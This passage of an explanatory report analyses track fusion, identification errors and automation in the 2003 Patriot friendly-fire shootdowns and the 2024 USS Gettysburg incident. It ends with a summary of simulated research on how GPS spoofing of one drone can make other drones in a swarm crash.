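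A measurement also takes up less space than a track. Bath counts six numbers for a three-dimensional measurement and its uncertainty, and 33 for a track with a full account of its possible errors. But ships have to send measurements constantly over very reliable radio. Bath wanted no more than about one message in 100 to go missing, and preferably no more than one in 1,000. The first CEC equipment weighed about four tonnes per ship. Modern electronics are much lighter, but network capacity is still a constraint, as shown by the Ukrainian drones that overloaded their own network.

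Recording where data came from takes more capacity as the network grows. Noack and colleagues warn that tracking every dependency in a large network often takes too much memory and computing. The shared part also becomes harder to subtract after several predictions, because the software has mixed it with assumptions about how the aircraft moves. Bath describes a compromise called a tracklet, a short piece of track built only from measurements that the sender has not used in an earlier message. Tracklets reduce the traffic, but they smooth out some of the detail needed to follow a sudden turn.

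Covariance intersection needs only the estimates and their variances, so it suits messages of unknown history. But it cannot correct a bad input. A radar with an 870-metre bias and a reported error of 10 metres will still pull the track to the wrong place, and so will an enemy who inserts a false position with a small variance.

A sensible network would share measurements where its radios allow, tracklets where they do not, and use covariance intersection for everything else. Small drones will probably depend on covariance intersection more than ships do, because they have less radio capacity and their connections change more often.

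None of these methods establishes who is flying the aircraft, so the software should keep evidence of identity separate from evidence of position. An IFF reply contains both, so its position can update the track, but its code should go into a separate record with the time and source. A crew can then check whether an identification came before a gap in the track or a close pass by another aircraft, when the track could have switched to a different aircraft.

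Software can also double count evidence about an aircraft's identity. Suppose an aircraft is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and one observation makes "hostile" four times as likely as "friendly". The probability that it is hostile is then 80 per cent. If two other ships relay that observation and the software treats the three reports as independent, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, and the probability rises to 98 per cent. An officer who would have asked for another check at 80 per cent might well fire at 98 per cent.

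## Patriot friendly fire in Iraq in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three crew members. Between the shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that was tracking him. In both shootdowns, the Patriot software reported an enemy missile, and the people who could have stopped the launch believed it.

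A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van in which a small crew watches the screens. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, says the batteries' job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

### The Tornado

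Late on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew then fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

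The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and its lack of an IFF response. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were broad enough that a descending jet could meet them. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq had. Anti-radiation missiles are normally launched from aircraft, and Iraq's air force had not flown since the invasion began.

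The missing IFF reply was also weaker evidence than it looked. The software had already used it to classify the aircraft as a missile, so a crew that saw the missile symbol and then noticed the missing reply could easily count the same evidence twice.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. It found no firm evidence that the equipment had answered a query during the mission. The battery could send encrypted queries but lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes would have helped only if the fault had left Mode 1 working.

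The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture. The Tornado was one of a pair flying home by the published procedure, but the planners who wrote that procedure had not allowed for the Patriots' positions.

The battery crew could have prevented the launch by waiting. The board believed that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The board said the crew had about a minute to decide, but John Hawley, an Army psychologist, later put the time at less than 10 seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives a figure of three minutes from classification to impact, which may include the missile's flight. The board's figure is probably the best because the board had the aircraft's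 data recorder and statements from both sides.

### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 50 kilometres south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to a US Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. He knew that a radar was tracking him but not whose it was, and he mistook the battery for an enemy one.

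A radar lock did not prove that the battery was about to fire. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Lambeth on other crews who found Patriots tracking them. They made violent turns and called the controllers aboard radar planes, who could ask the battery to break its lock. The F-16 pilot might have done the same, though this would have carried some risk if the radar had been Iraqi.

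The battery's crew may not have been at the controls to stop a launch. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that they had taken cover from mortar fire and left the radar and launchers on automatic. The claim comes from a single military news site, and the official accounts do not mention it.

### What automatic mode changes

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, a human is only on the loop, so the system fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, an operator can abort a missile in flight.

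Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced it in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left operators too little time to manage each step. Hawley had heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army was confident in the system afterward.

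In semi-automatic mode, a crew can have full authority over firing and still leave the real decision to the software. If the rules permit firing at an anti-radiation missile and the software classifies a track as one, the crew only has to judge whether the classification is right. That is hard to do when they have no other information and have been trained to trust the classification. The Ministry of Defence's account of the Tornado shootdown fits this description.

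### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no missile could launch until someone switched a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before anything fired.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that he had named American Patriots among his main worries in his last email home. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of what followed. A battery near Karbala reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command centre also labelled the track an Iraqi missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front reported the missile too and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports left everyone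 "increasingly confident".

Their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed, as in the earlier example of relayed observations. Both batteries had the same kind of radar and presumably similar software, so one flaw could have caused the same error in both, and the command centre was relying on their reports.

What the radars detected is still uncertain. Central Command says that the batteries mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley wrote much the same in 2007, but by 2017 he attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. In this version there was no missile, and the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found nothing at the tracked position, and homed in on White's jet. This would explain why the system tracked something much faster than an F/A-18, which Central Command's summary does not explain. The full investigation reports might resolve this, but Hawley describes them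 as classified.

The accounts of the order also differ. The Post says the command centre ordered a launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* says the centre ordered the battery to launch status, in breach of procedure. According to Hawley, the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready" and did not intend a launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the order caused one.

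That officer could have prevented it by checking the mode first, and a battery crew could have halted the engagement. There was little time to abort once the missiles were in the air. White's father said they hit less than 10 seconds after his son saw them. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting, which Hawley considered unfair hindsight. Central Command announced that nobody would face discipline.

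Keeping launchers on standby gave a person the final say, but it meant that an order to prepare the launchers was implicitly a decision to fire. American doctrine keeps those two steps separate.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counts about 62 Patriot batteries in the war, up to 40 of them American and 22 allied. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed that eight of these engagements succeeded, and the Board judged that the ninth probably did. Crews did not engage another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were likely to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

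Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American batteries, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Friendly fire therefore made up 18 per cent of engagements. With one fewer mistake it would have been 10 per cent, so the figure is a poor guide to another war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,500 sorties.

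The error rate was tiny per flight and high per engagement because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Suppose the software checks every flight once and recognises all nine missiles. Then

friendly share of alarms = false alarms / (false alarms + 9)

| False alarms per friendly flight | Number of false alarms | Friendly share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 98% |
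| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |

Even if a classifier were right about 99.9 per cent of friendly aircraft, more than four in five of its alarms would be wrong. The Patriot's software raised more than two false alarms. In an investigation broadcast by CBS-11 News (2004), Robert Riggs, a reporter who travelled with a Patriot unit, found that friendly aircraft had shown up as incoming missiles. In an account kept by the AI Incident Database, he recalls a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, running into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!"

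The table also simplifies the number of chances to make a mistake. One flight could pass several batteries, and the Board estimated that the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. At two million observations, a false alarm rate of one in a million would produce two false alarms. The errors would be unevenly distributed, because a Tornado whose IFF has failed is at risk from every battery it passes, while most aircraft face very little risk.

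Nor does a high share of false alarms always mean that a crew should hold fire. Suppose a ballistic missile would kill 50 people, a mistaken launch would kill an aircraft's crew of two, and there is no time for another check. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, firing saves lives on average when

50p > 2(1 − p), or p > 4 per cent

At one false alarm per 1,000 flights, 18 per cent of alarms are real, so the crew should fire. An anti-radiation missile threatens far fewer people because it aims at a radar. If it would kill one person, the probability that the alarm is real has to exceed 67 per cent to justify firing. The rarity of real threats is therefore a much stronger reason to wait in the Tornado's case, where the battery was protecting itself. The F-16's missile was a real anti-radiation missile, and it hit a Patriot radar without injuring anyone.

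### What the investigators found

The Board considered Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success but identified three failings behind the friendly fire. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems could not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks rather than to a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights. The Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for operators.

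Hawley studied why operators had used so little of the control they already had. Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory for help in 2004 and described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team read the investigation reports, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

Earlier tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. The developers had not fully fixed the problem, and warnings about it had not reached the training courses. Testers had assumed that operators would catch the mistakes but had never checked whether they did. Crews practised fixed drills and learned to trust the system "without question". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

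This helps to reconcile two descriptions of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence calls them fully trained, while a British press report in the AI Incident Database (2004) calls them inexperienced. They could have completed everything the Army required without ever practising how to spot a false alarm, which the ministry says their training neglected.

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had some stake in being right. But the Board and Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, reached similar conclusions about trust and automation. Coyle told SpaceNews that operators could have more say in the decision without slowing it too much.

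### Whether the changes worked

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The batteries did not fire again in that war, but no more ballistic missiles arrived, so the rule was never tested against one. Hawley thought Air Force approval would often come too late. In 2017 he wrote that similar restrictions were still in force.

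The Army later revised the software, trained crews on incidents like those of 2003 and taught them to question the system's labels. It also tried out a Fire Coordination Center, which would move the decision to fire from two people in a van to a battalion command post with a wider view.

Hawley reported that simulated friendly fire was still "all-too-frequent" in tests of PDB-6, the first big software revision. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, found that PDB-6 increased some operators' workload and demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. During ground tests of the next version, Patriot misclassified some targets and engaged some it should not have, according to DOT&E's *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. The Army could not test Mode 5, a new form of IFF, because civil aviation officials worried about its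 signals.

Around 2014, DOT&E reported that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements, there was no money to fix this, and managers had accepted the risk to the coming test. In 2017 DOT&E again found the training inadequate, as it had in the three previous user tests, although Patriot hit all five targets in that year's flight tests. DOT&E was still asking for exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, the conditions that had caused trouble in 2003.

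These reports give no misclassification rates, so they don't show how much the software improved. They show much more clearly that training was still inadequate after the Army changed it.

Recent combat adds little evidence about Patriot. Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences when three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, but *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (The War Zone, 2026) cites a report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot them down. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports that another American aircraft apparently shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. If both accounts are correct, fighter pilots can also shoot down friendly aircraft by mistake, as Patriot crews did in 2003.

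### Too much automation, or too little preparation

The 2003 shootdowns can be read as evidence that Patriot was too automatic, or that the Army had not prepared people to supervise it. The possible remedies would have affected the two shootdowns differently.

| Remedy | Would it have saved the Tornado? | Would it have saved the F/A-18? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Probably not; the crew believed the label | Probably; an order to get ready would not have fired a missile |
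| Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Probably | No |
| Working IFF on the aircraft | Yes | Probably not, if the track was false |
| Better link to headquarters | Probably | No; headquarters shared the mistake |
| Training on false alarms | Possibly | Possibly |

Automation better explains the F/A-18 shootdown. Training might have prevented the officer's mistake about the mode, but a system that fires when someone says "ready" is badly designed for people under pressure. Poor crew preparation better explains the Tornado shootdown, although better preparation alone may not have been enough. Even an expert crew would have had about a minute to decide, with no IFF reply and no view of the surrounding traffic.

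Hawley later came to doubt that even trained people can supervise such a system reliably. If he is right, a weapon that depends on their supervision is too automatic for its job, and the second reading is harder to use as a defence of automation.

Hawley also thought semi-automatic mode gave too little help against ballistic missiles, so it was not a simple answer. Patriot lacked an intermediate mode, such as one in which a person approves each engagement once and the software handles the rest. With nine missiles in 30 days, operators would have had time to give that approval, though in a mass attack they might not.

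The remedy for the Tornado's fault was simpler. After the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off. This check would probably have exposed the fault before the Tornado flew near a Patriot on its way home.

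## The USS Gettysburg friendly fire of 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea. Both aircrew ejected, and nobody was seriously hurt. The cruiser also fired at a second Super Hornet and narrowly missed, and its crew targeted a third without firing. The main faults were aboard the ship, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado got no IFF reply because of a fault in the aircraft.

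Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, whose jets had just begun attacking Houthi forces in Yemen. As the senior ship in the region with the Aegis radar and missile system, it was in charge of air defence for the strike group. It was the first cruiser of its class to be deeply modernised, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, so old equipment is not an obvious explanation for the shootdown.

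### Two launches in about a minute

The Houthis answered the carrier's first strikes sooner than the Americans expected. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* describes several hours in which the carrier group defended itself against drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, while commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised by the change and raised his concern with his superiors, Air Force Times reports. The air wing's defence briefing had not reached every unit, and some radio messages went unacknowledged as the jets returned. People aboard the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

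A Super Hornet was still descending to the carrier after refuelling other jets when the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg mistook it for a Houthi missile and fired an SM-2, a long-range anti-aircraft missile. The jet's crew watched the launch and assumed the target was a drone, until the SM-2 turned toward them. About a minute later, Gettysburg fired at another Super Hornet, which had recently refuelled from the first. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the second jet's pilot accelerated with his afterburners and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind him.

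Accounts differ on the time of the launches. Air Force Times, drawing on the Navy's 152-page investigation, puts them at 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December, or about 2:25 a.m. on 22 December in Yemen. This is the safest time to use because it comes from the investigators' own timeline. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) gives 11:25 p.m. as the local time, probably by mistake. The War Zone puts the launches shortly before 2 a.m. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, puts them at about 3 a.m.

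### Almost five minutes without an order

At 11:25 the strike group's legal adviser noticed that the supposed missile appeared as a friendly, or "blue", track. Then somebody said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer running the watch for the strike group's admiral, could have ordered the cruiser to stop, but investigators found that he gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes after the first report.

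Under the Navy's "command by negation," Gettysburg could act unless the admiral's staff overruled it. A prompt order might have prevented the second launch, which came about a minute after the first. Later orders could have protected only the third jet, so most of the five minutes probably did not affect the outcome. But nobody on the carrier could have known that the cruiser would fire only two missiles.

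Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot. Others tried to intervene. Eyer, who wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on people familiar with parts of the case, says that someone on the carrier announced over the air defence radio that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough to be heard. The War Zone also reports that people aboard the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The staff's veto could therefore work only if a warning could get through to a crew who thought they were under attack.

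### What each fault took away

The cruiser normally had several ways to recognise a returning jet. Most of them were unreliable that night.

A fighter automatically reports its position and identity over Link 16. The network had been dropping out for weeks, and that evening it failed for about three hours, until around nine. The investigation also lists a fault with the position reports themselves among the ship's deficiencies. Without those reports, the crew had to identify the jet from other evidence. Eyer had heard that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at the time, so some of the trouble may have been in the aircraft.

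The identification friend or foe (IFF) displays sometimes showed old replies or failed to show replies in Mode 5, which are encrypted and which only friendly units can send. An old reply can leave a friendly mark where an aircraft used to be, while the radar contact at its current position appears without a reply. The crew then cannot tell whether the aircraft did not reply or the display failed to show its reply.

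IFF replies also failed to match tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), the network that combines the ships' radar measurements. The ship could have an accurate track of a jet and a valid reply from it but still display the jet as unidentified because the software had not matched the two. Eyer claims that CEC was completely down and that the ship had not reported this. But the investigators describe IFF failing to match CEC, which suggests that the network was working at least some of the time. According to a Business Insider story republished by Ubiratã Online, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's core system for working with other units early in the deployment.

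Gettysburg's crew reduced the main radar's coverage to protect their Seahawk helicopter as it landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. Eyer says one operator had already received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet that the ship later shot down. That reply was still good evidence, but the reduction in coverage had separated it from the jet's radar contact. When the radar found the jet again, somebody labelled the new contact a "vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming anti-ship missile.

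An E-2D Hawkeye, a propeller aircraft with a large radar, was flying overhead and might otherwise have tracked the jet during the landing. But its radar was also having problems, so the cruiser lost its best outside check at about the time it needed one.

Several of these checks may have shared a weakness. Eyer says that Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic warfare reports all got stuck in the same program, which the Navy had rushed to the ship without disclosing its faults. He says an operator had recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message never got through. Three checks that each fail 10 per cent of the time will all fail together 0.1 per cent of the time if they are independent, but up to 10 per cent of the time if every failure comes from the same program. The Navy has not publicly confirmed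 this part of Eyer's account, though its officials acknowledged faults in the Aegis software.

### How a missing reply became evidence of an enemy

While the jets were returning, the watch changed in the cruiser's combat information centre, the room from which its crew directs combat. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF was malfunctioning and saw the jets as unknown contacts.

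Somebody aboard knew about the faults. CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre on air power, reports that the watch officer's logbook recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shootdown, or nearly three per six-hour watch. But the logbook was useful only to people who had read it or heard about it.

A missing IFF reply is stronger evidence of a missile when the IFF works reliably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten unidentified contacts approaching the ship is a missile, which never replies, and the rest are friendly jets.

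| Friendly replies that reach the operator | How much likelier silence is from a missile than from a jet | Chance that a silent contact is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50 times | 85% |
| 50% | 2 times | 18% |
| None | Equally likely | 10% |

When a contact doesn't reply to working IFF equipment, a one-in-ten chance that it is an enemy becomes a strong case, but if the equipment has failed, the operator has learned nothing and should still think that nine contacts in ten are friendly. The new watch would have judged the jets by the table's first row, which assumes working IFF, while the ship's equipment belonged somewhere further down. How far down is unclear, because a count of failures doesn't include how long each one lasted.

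An intermittent fault is particularly misleading. If the IFF had failed completely, replies from every friendly aircraft would have stopped at once, and the crew would probably have noticed. Because the crew could still see some valid replies, the equipment seemed to be working, and a missing reply seemed to be evidence that an aircraft was not friendly.

The belief that every friendly aircraft had landed made this worse, because it implied that a contact that didn't respond to IFF could not be one of the carrier's jets, even if the IFF was faulty. Eyer adds that the ships were under orders much like "weapons free", so failing to identify a contact as friendly had much the same effect as identifying it as an enemy.

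### What the investigators blamed

The Navy released its findings in December 2025. Its public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means challenging a suspected mistake until someone deals with it. The summary does not mention the equipment.

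Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. It returned three days before the shootdown and took no part in planning the first strikes. Over the whole deployment, the cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart. One strike group official told investigators that he would have liked more than two days of group exercises, because the group had time only to complete a checklist, not to try another approach when something failed.

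These findings help explain why the crew misjudged what the jets were doing. A crew that had worked with the air wing longer might have known which aircraft were still in the air, or at least whom to ask. The investigators concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, the investigators also faulted crew members for relying too much on the ship's technology, much as the Patriot crews had in 2003.

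The investigators criticized the captain most. They found his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him, though they accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. The investigators also found that he could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and the crew's skills.

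That judgement is fairer for some faults than for others. A captain can reasonably be expected to know that his IFF is failing eleven times a day and to make sure each new watch knows too. He can hardly be blamed for software faults that nobody had told him about, if Eyer is right about those. Eyer feared that blaming one captain would let the Navy avoid harder questions, such as why it had certified a ship with poor training results for deployment. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, did accept some responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the group.

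Hodges handed over command in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, and Eyer says the Navy did not fire him. Officials would not say whom they had disciplined. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that the possible measures ranged from making someone requalify for a watch to proceedings under military law.

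The Navy has since spent more than $55 million to correct deficiencies in the Aegis system. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem existed across the surface fleet, not only on cruisers. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives, led by its development centre for surface and mine warfare. The software work was still under way in December 2025. Officials gave no figures for how often ships misidentified aircraft before or after the changes, so the spending does not show that the faults have been fixed.

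### Friendly fire since then

The shootdown of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 is less clear. US Central Command first blamed Kuwaiti air defences. That may be compatible with later reports that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot shot them down, since fighters can be part of a country's air defences. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* compares the case with Gettysburg and asks whether the F-15Es failed to send IFF replies or the Kuwaiti side failed to recognise them. As of early December 2026, no published inquiry seems to have answered this or confirmed the reports about the pilot. If one pilot did shoot down all three, one mistaken belief probably lasted through several attacks, as it did aboard Gettysburg.

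Central Command was quicker to explain the loss of the F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Two days later, after a preliminary investigation, it confirmed the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

### A machine with the same data

If Gettysburg's software had held engagement authority that night, under the rule to engage anything not positively identified as friendly, it would almost certainly have fired at both jets, and probably sooner than the crew did. It would have registered an approaching contact with no visible Mode 5 reply and no position report. It might well have fired at the third jet too, because nothing in the rule would have made it hesitate as the crew did.

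The ship had an automatic safeguard against friendly fire. Eyer says the missile system queries a target by IFF before every launch and will not fire if it gets a valid Mode 5 reply. However, it does not block a launch when there is no reply. That makes sense, since an enemy missile will never send one, but a fault in the IFF can therefore disable the safeguard without warning.

A better program might have outperformed the crew. Software retains the fault log when the watch changes, and it could have kept the jet's earlier Mode 5 reply as evidence through the helicopter landing. It could also have calculated how weak a missing reply was as evidence. But it would have needed access to that information, and some of the best evidence came by voice, including the carrier's warning. If the report about the jet's radar emissions was stuck in the ship's software, a machine relying on that software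 would have missed it too.

Automation would also have spread the failure to other ships. More than 30 American warships took part in the Red Sea fighting, and the IFF problem existed across the fleet. The Gettysburg incident was the most serious friendly fire of the campaign, which is weak evidence that other crews found ways around the problem. Ships running identical software would all have handled it the same way.

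### Checks that could have withheld the label

Whether a person or a machine makes the decision, the system should confirm that a sensor is working before treating a lack of data from it as evidence. Several simple checks could have helped Gettysburg.

| Check | Problem it could have revealed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Query aircraft whose identity is already certain | IFF replies not reaching the display | Stop counting silence as hostile |
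| Show the age of every reply | Stale IFF displays | Query again |
| Count replies that match no track | IFF not matching CEC | Look for a stray reply near the contact |
| Remember friendly tracks lost during reduced radar coverage | A known jet reappearing as a new contact | Label it a possible friend |
| Compare aircraft launched with aircraft landed | The false belief that every jet was back | Ask the carrier |

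The first check could reveal a fault quickly. If a healthy system misses 2 per cent of friendly replies at random, the chance of missing three in a row from known friends is 0.02³, or eight in a million. Three such misses would be strong evidence of a fault. The fourth check becomes less useful with time, since a jet flying at 150 metres per second can be nine kilometres from its last known position after one minute. A new contact within that distance might be the same jet or a missile.

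None of these checks would have saved the jet if the crew could still fire at any unknown contact. A lower probability might not have stopped them either. In the Patriot example, firing was justified above 4 per cent. If a missile threatened as many lives here, even the 10 per cent in the last row of the earlier table would be enough when there is no time to learn more.

A health check is useful mainly because it prompts the crew to use whatever time they have. An anti-ship missile flying at 280 metres per second takes about 107 seconds to cover 30 kilometres, so at that distance the crew can spare 15 seconds to call the carrier and learn that its jets are still landing. At eight kilometres the missile is less than 30 seconds away, and the same call would use about half the time left. A sensible rule would therefore suspend "weapons free" for distant contacts while the IFF is faulty, and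 let the crew fire without an answer from the carrier once a contact comes within a set distance.

With eleven failures a day, such a rule would set off the warning so often that crews might start to ignore it. An enemy who could trigger the warning by jamming the IFF would also gain time for a real missile to get closer.

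## How one false position spreads through a simulated drone swarm

In a drone swarm, one drone that is wrong about its own position can misdirect the others, whereas the faults aboard Gettysburg misled one crew about the aircraft around their ship. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) simulated this swarm problem in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* and looked for cases in which one drone accepted a false position and a different drone crashed.

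Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver false signals that it accepts as real. Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of who sent them, so a receiver can lock on to a stronger counterfeit. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, but many cheap drones have civilian receivers.

### How the error reaches another drone

The simulated swarms had no central controller. Each drone measured its own position, exchanged position data with the others and set its own speed and direction. Its control rule calculated one velocity for reaching the destination, one for avoiding collisions and one for staying in formation, then added the three together.

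Suppose, with invented numbers, that drone B is approaching a tree. The avoidance part of the rule pushes B right at 2 metres per second, while the formation part pulls it left, toward drone A, at 0.5 metres per second. B therefore moves right at 1.5 metres per second and clears the tree. If A then reports a false position farther to the left, it seems to be leaving the formation, so the pull to the left grows to 2 metres per second. The two parts cancel out, and B flies straight into the tree.

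Drone B's receiver, motors and software all worked as designed. Yao and colleagues call this weakness a swarm propagation vulnerability. The resulting crash is hard to trace because the drone that crashed had no fault and the spoofed drone may still be flying. A false position on one Reaper would not steer the Reaper beside it, because the aircraft share nothing automatically.

### Searching for failures

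The team tested two well-known control algorithms in a simulator. The Vicsek algorithm, published in 2018, moves a swarm to a destination in formation, in this case about 230 metres past one obstacle. Swarms using the older Olfati-Saber algorithm, from 2002, explored a square 300 metres on each side with 14 obstacles. The swarms had 5, 10 or 15 drones, and the false position was off by one of two distances, both small enough to pass as ordinary GPS error in most defences. The team ran 100 missions for each combination of swarm size and distance, or 600 per algorithm. Without spoofing, no drone collided with anything.

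Trying every combination of drones, directions and times would take too long, so the team used fuzzing, an automated search for inputs that make a program fail. The original tool, described in *SwarmFuzz* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023), mapped which drones influenced which others and started with the most promising pairs. It found no failures in the Olfati-Saber algorithm, partly because the map did not suit the way those drones arranged themselves. The newer tool runs a mission with and without the false position. If another drone passes an obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in the other, an intermediate case may make it hit the obstacle, so the tool searches between the two.

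| Drones | Vicsek, original tool | Vicsek, newer tool | Olfati-Saber, newer tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.0% | 38.5% | 68.0% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 53.5% | 93.0% |
| 15 | 64.0% | 88.5% | 98.5% |
| Average | 48.8% | 60.2% | 86.5% |

These are the shares of missions in which the tool found at least one failure, averaged over the two sizes of error. They do not measure an attacker's chance of success, because the tool had information about the route and the obstacles and could replay the same mission many times. An attacker gets one attempt and has to deceive one receiver without disturbing its neighbours.

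A random search finds far fewer failures. In one set of five-drone missions, it found them in 8 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the original tool. Testers who tried random errors could therefore easily conclude that the swarm was safe. Scheidt and colleagues had warned about this before the CODE flights.

Larger swarms failed more often, but this may be because they were more crowded, as the drones started within the same limited area regardless of their number. In the 2023 tests, the drone at risk normally passed within four metres of the obstacle in 20 per cent of missions with five drones, 65 per cent with ten and 98 per cent with 15. A large swarm with more room might do no worse than a small one.

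The swarm can also enlarge the error. In *May the Swarm Be With You* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2022), the first demonstration of the problem, some drones hit an obstacle even though they would normally have missed it by more than the false offset.

The 2026 results have the same averages that Yao reported in 2023 in a master's thesis with the same title, *Framework for discovering GPS spoofing attacks in drone swarms*.

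### What nobody checked on real drones

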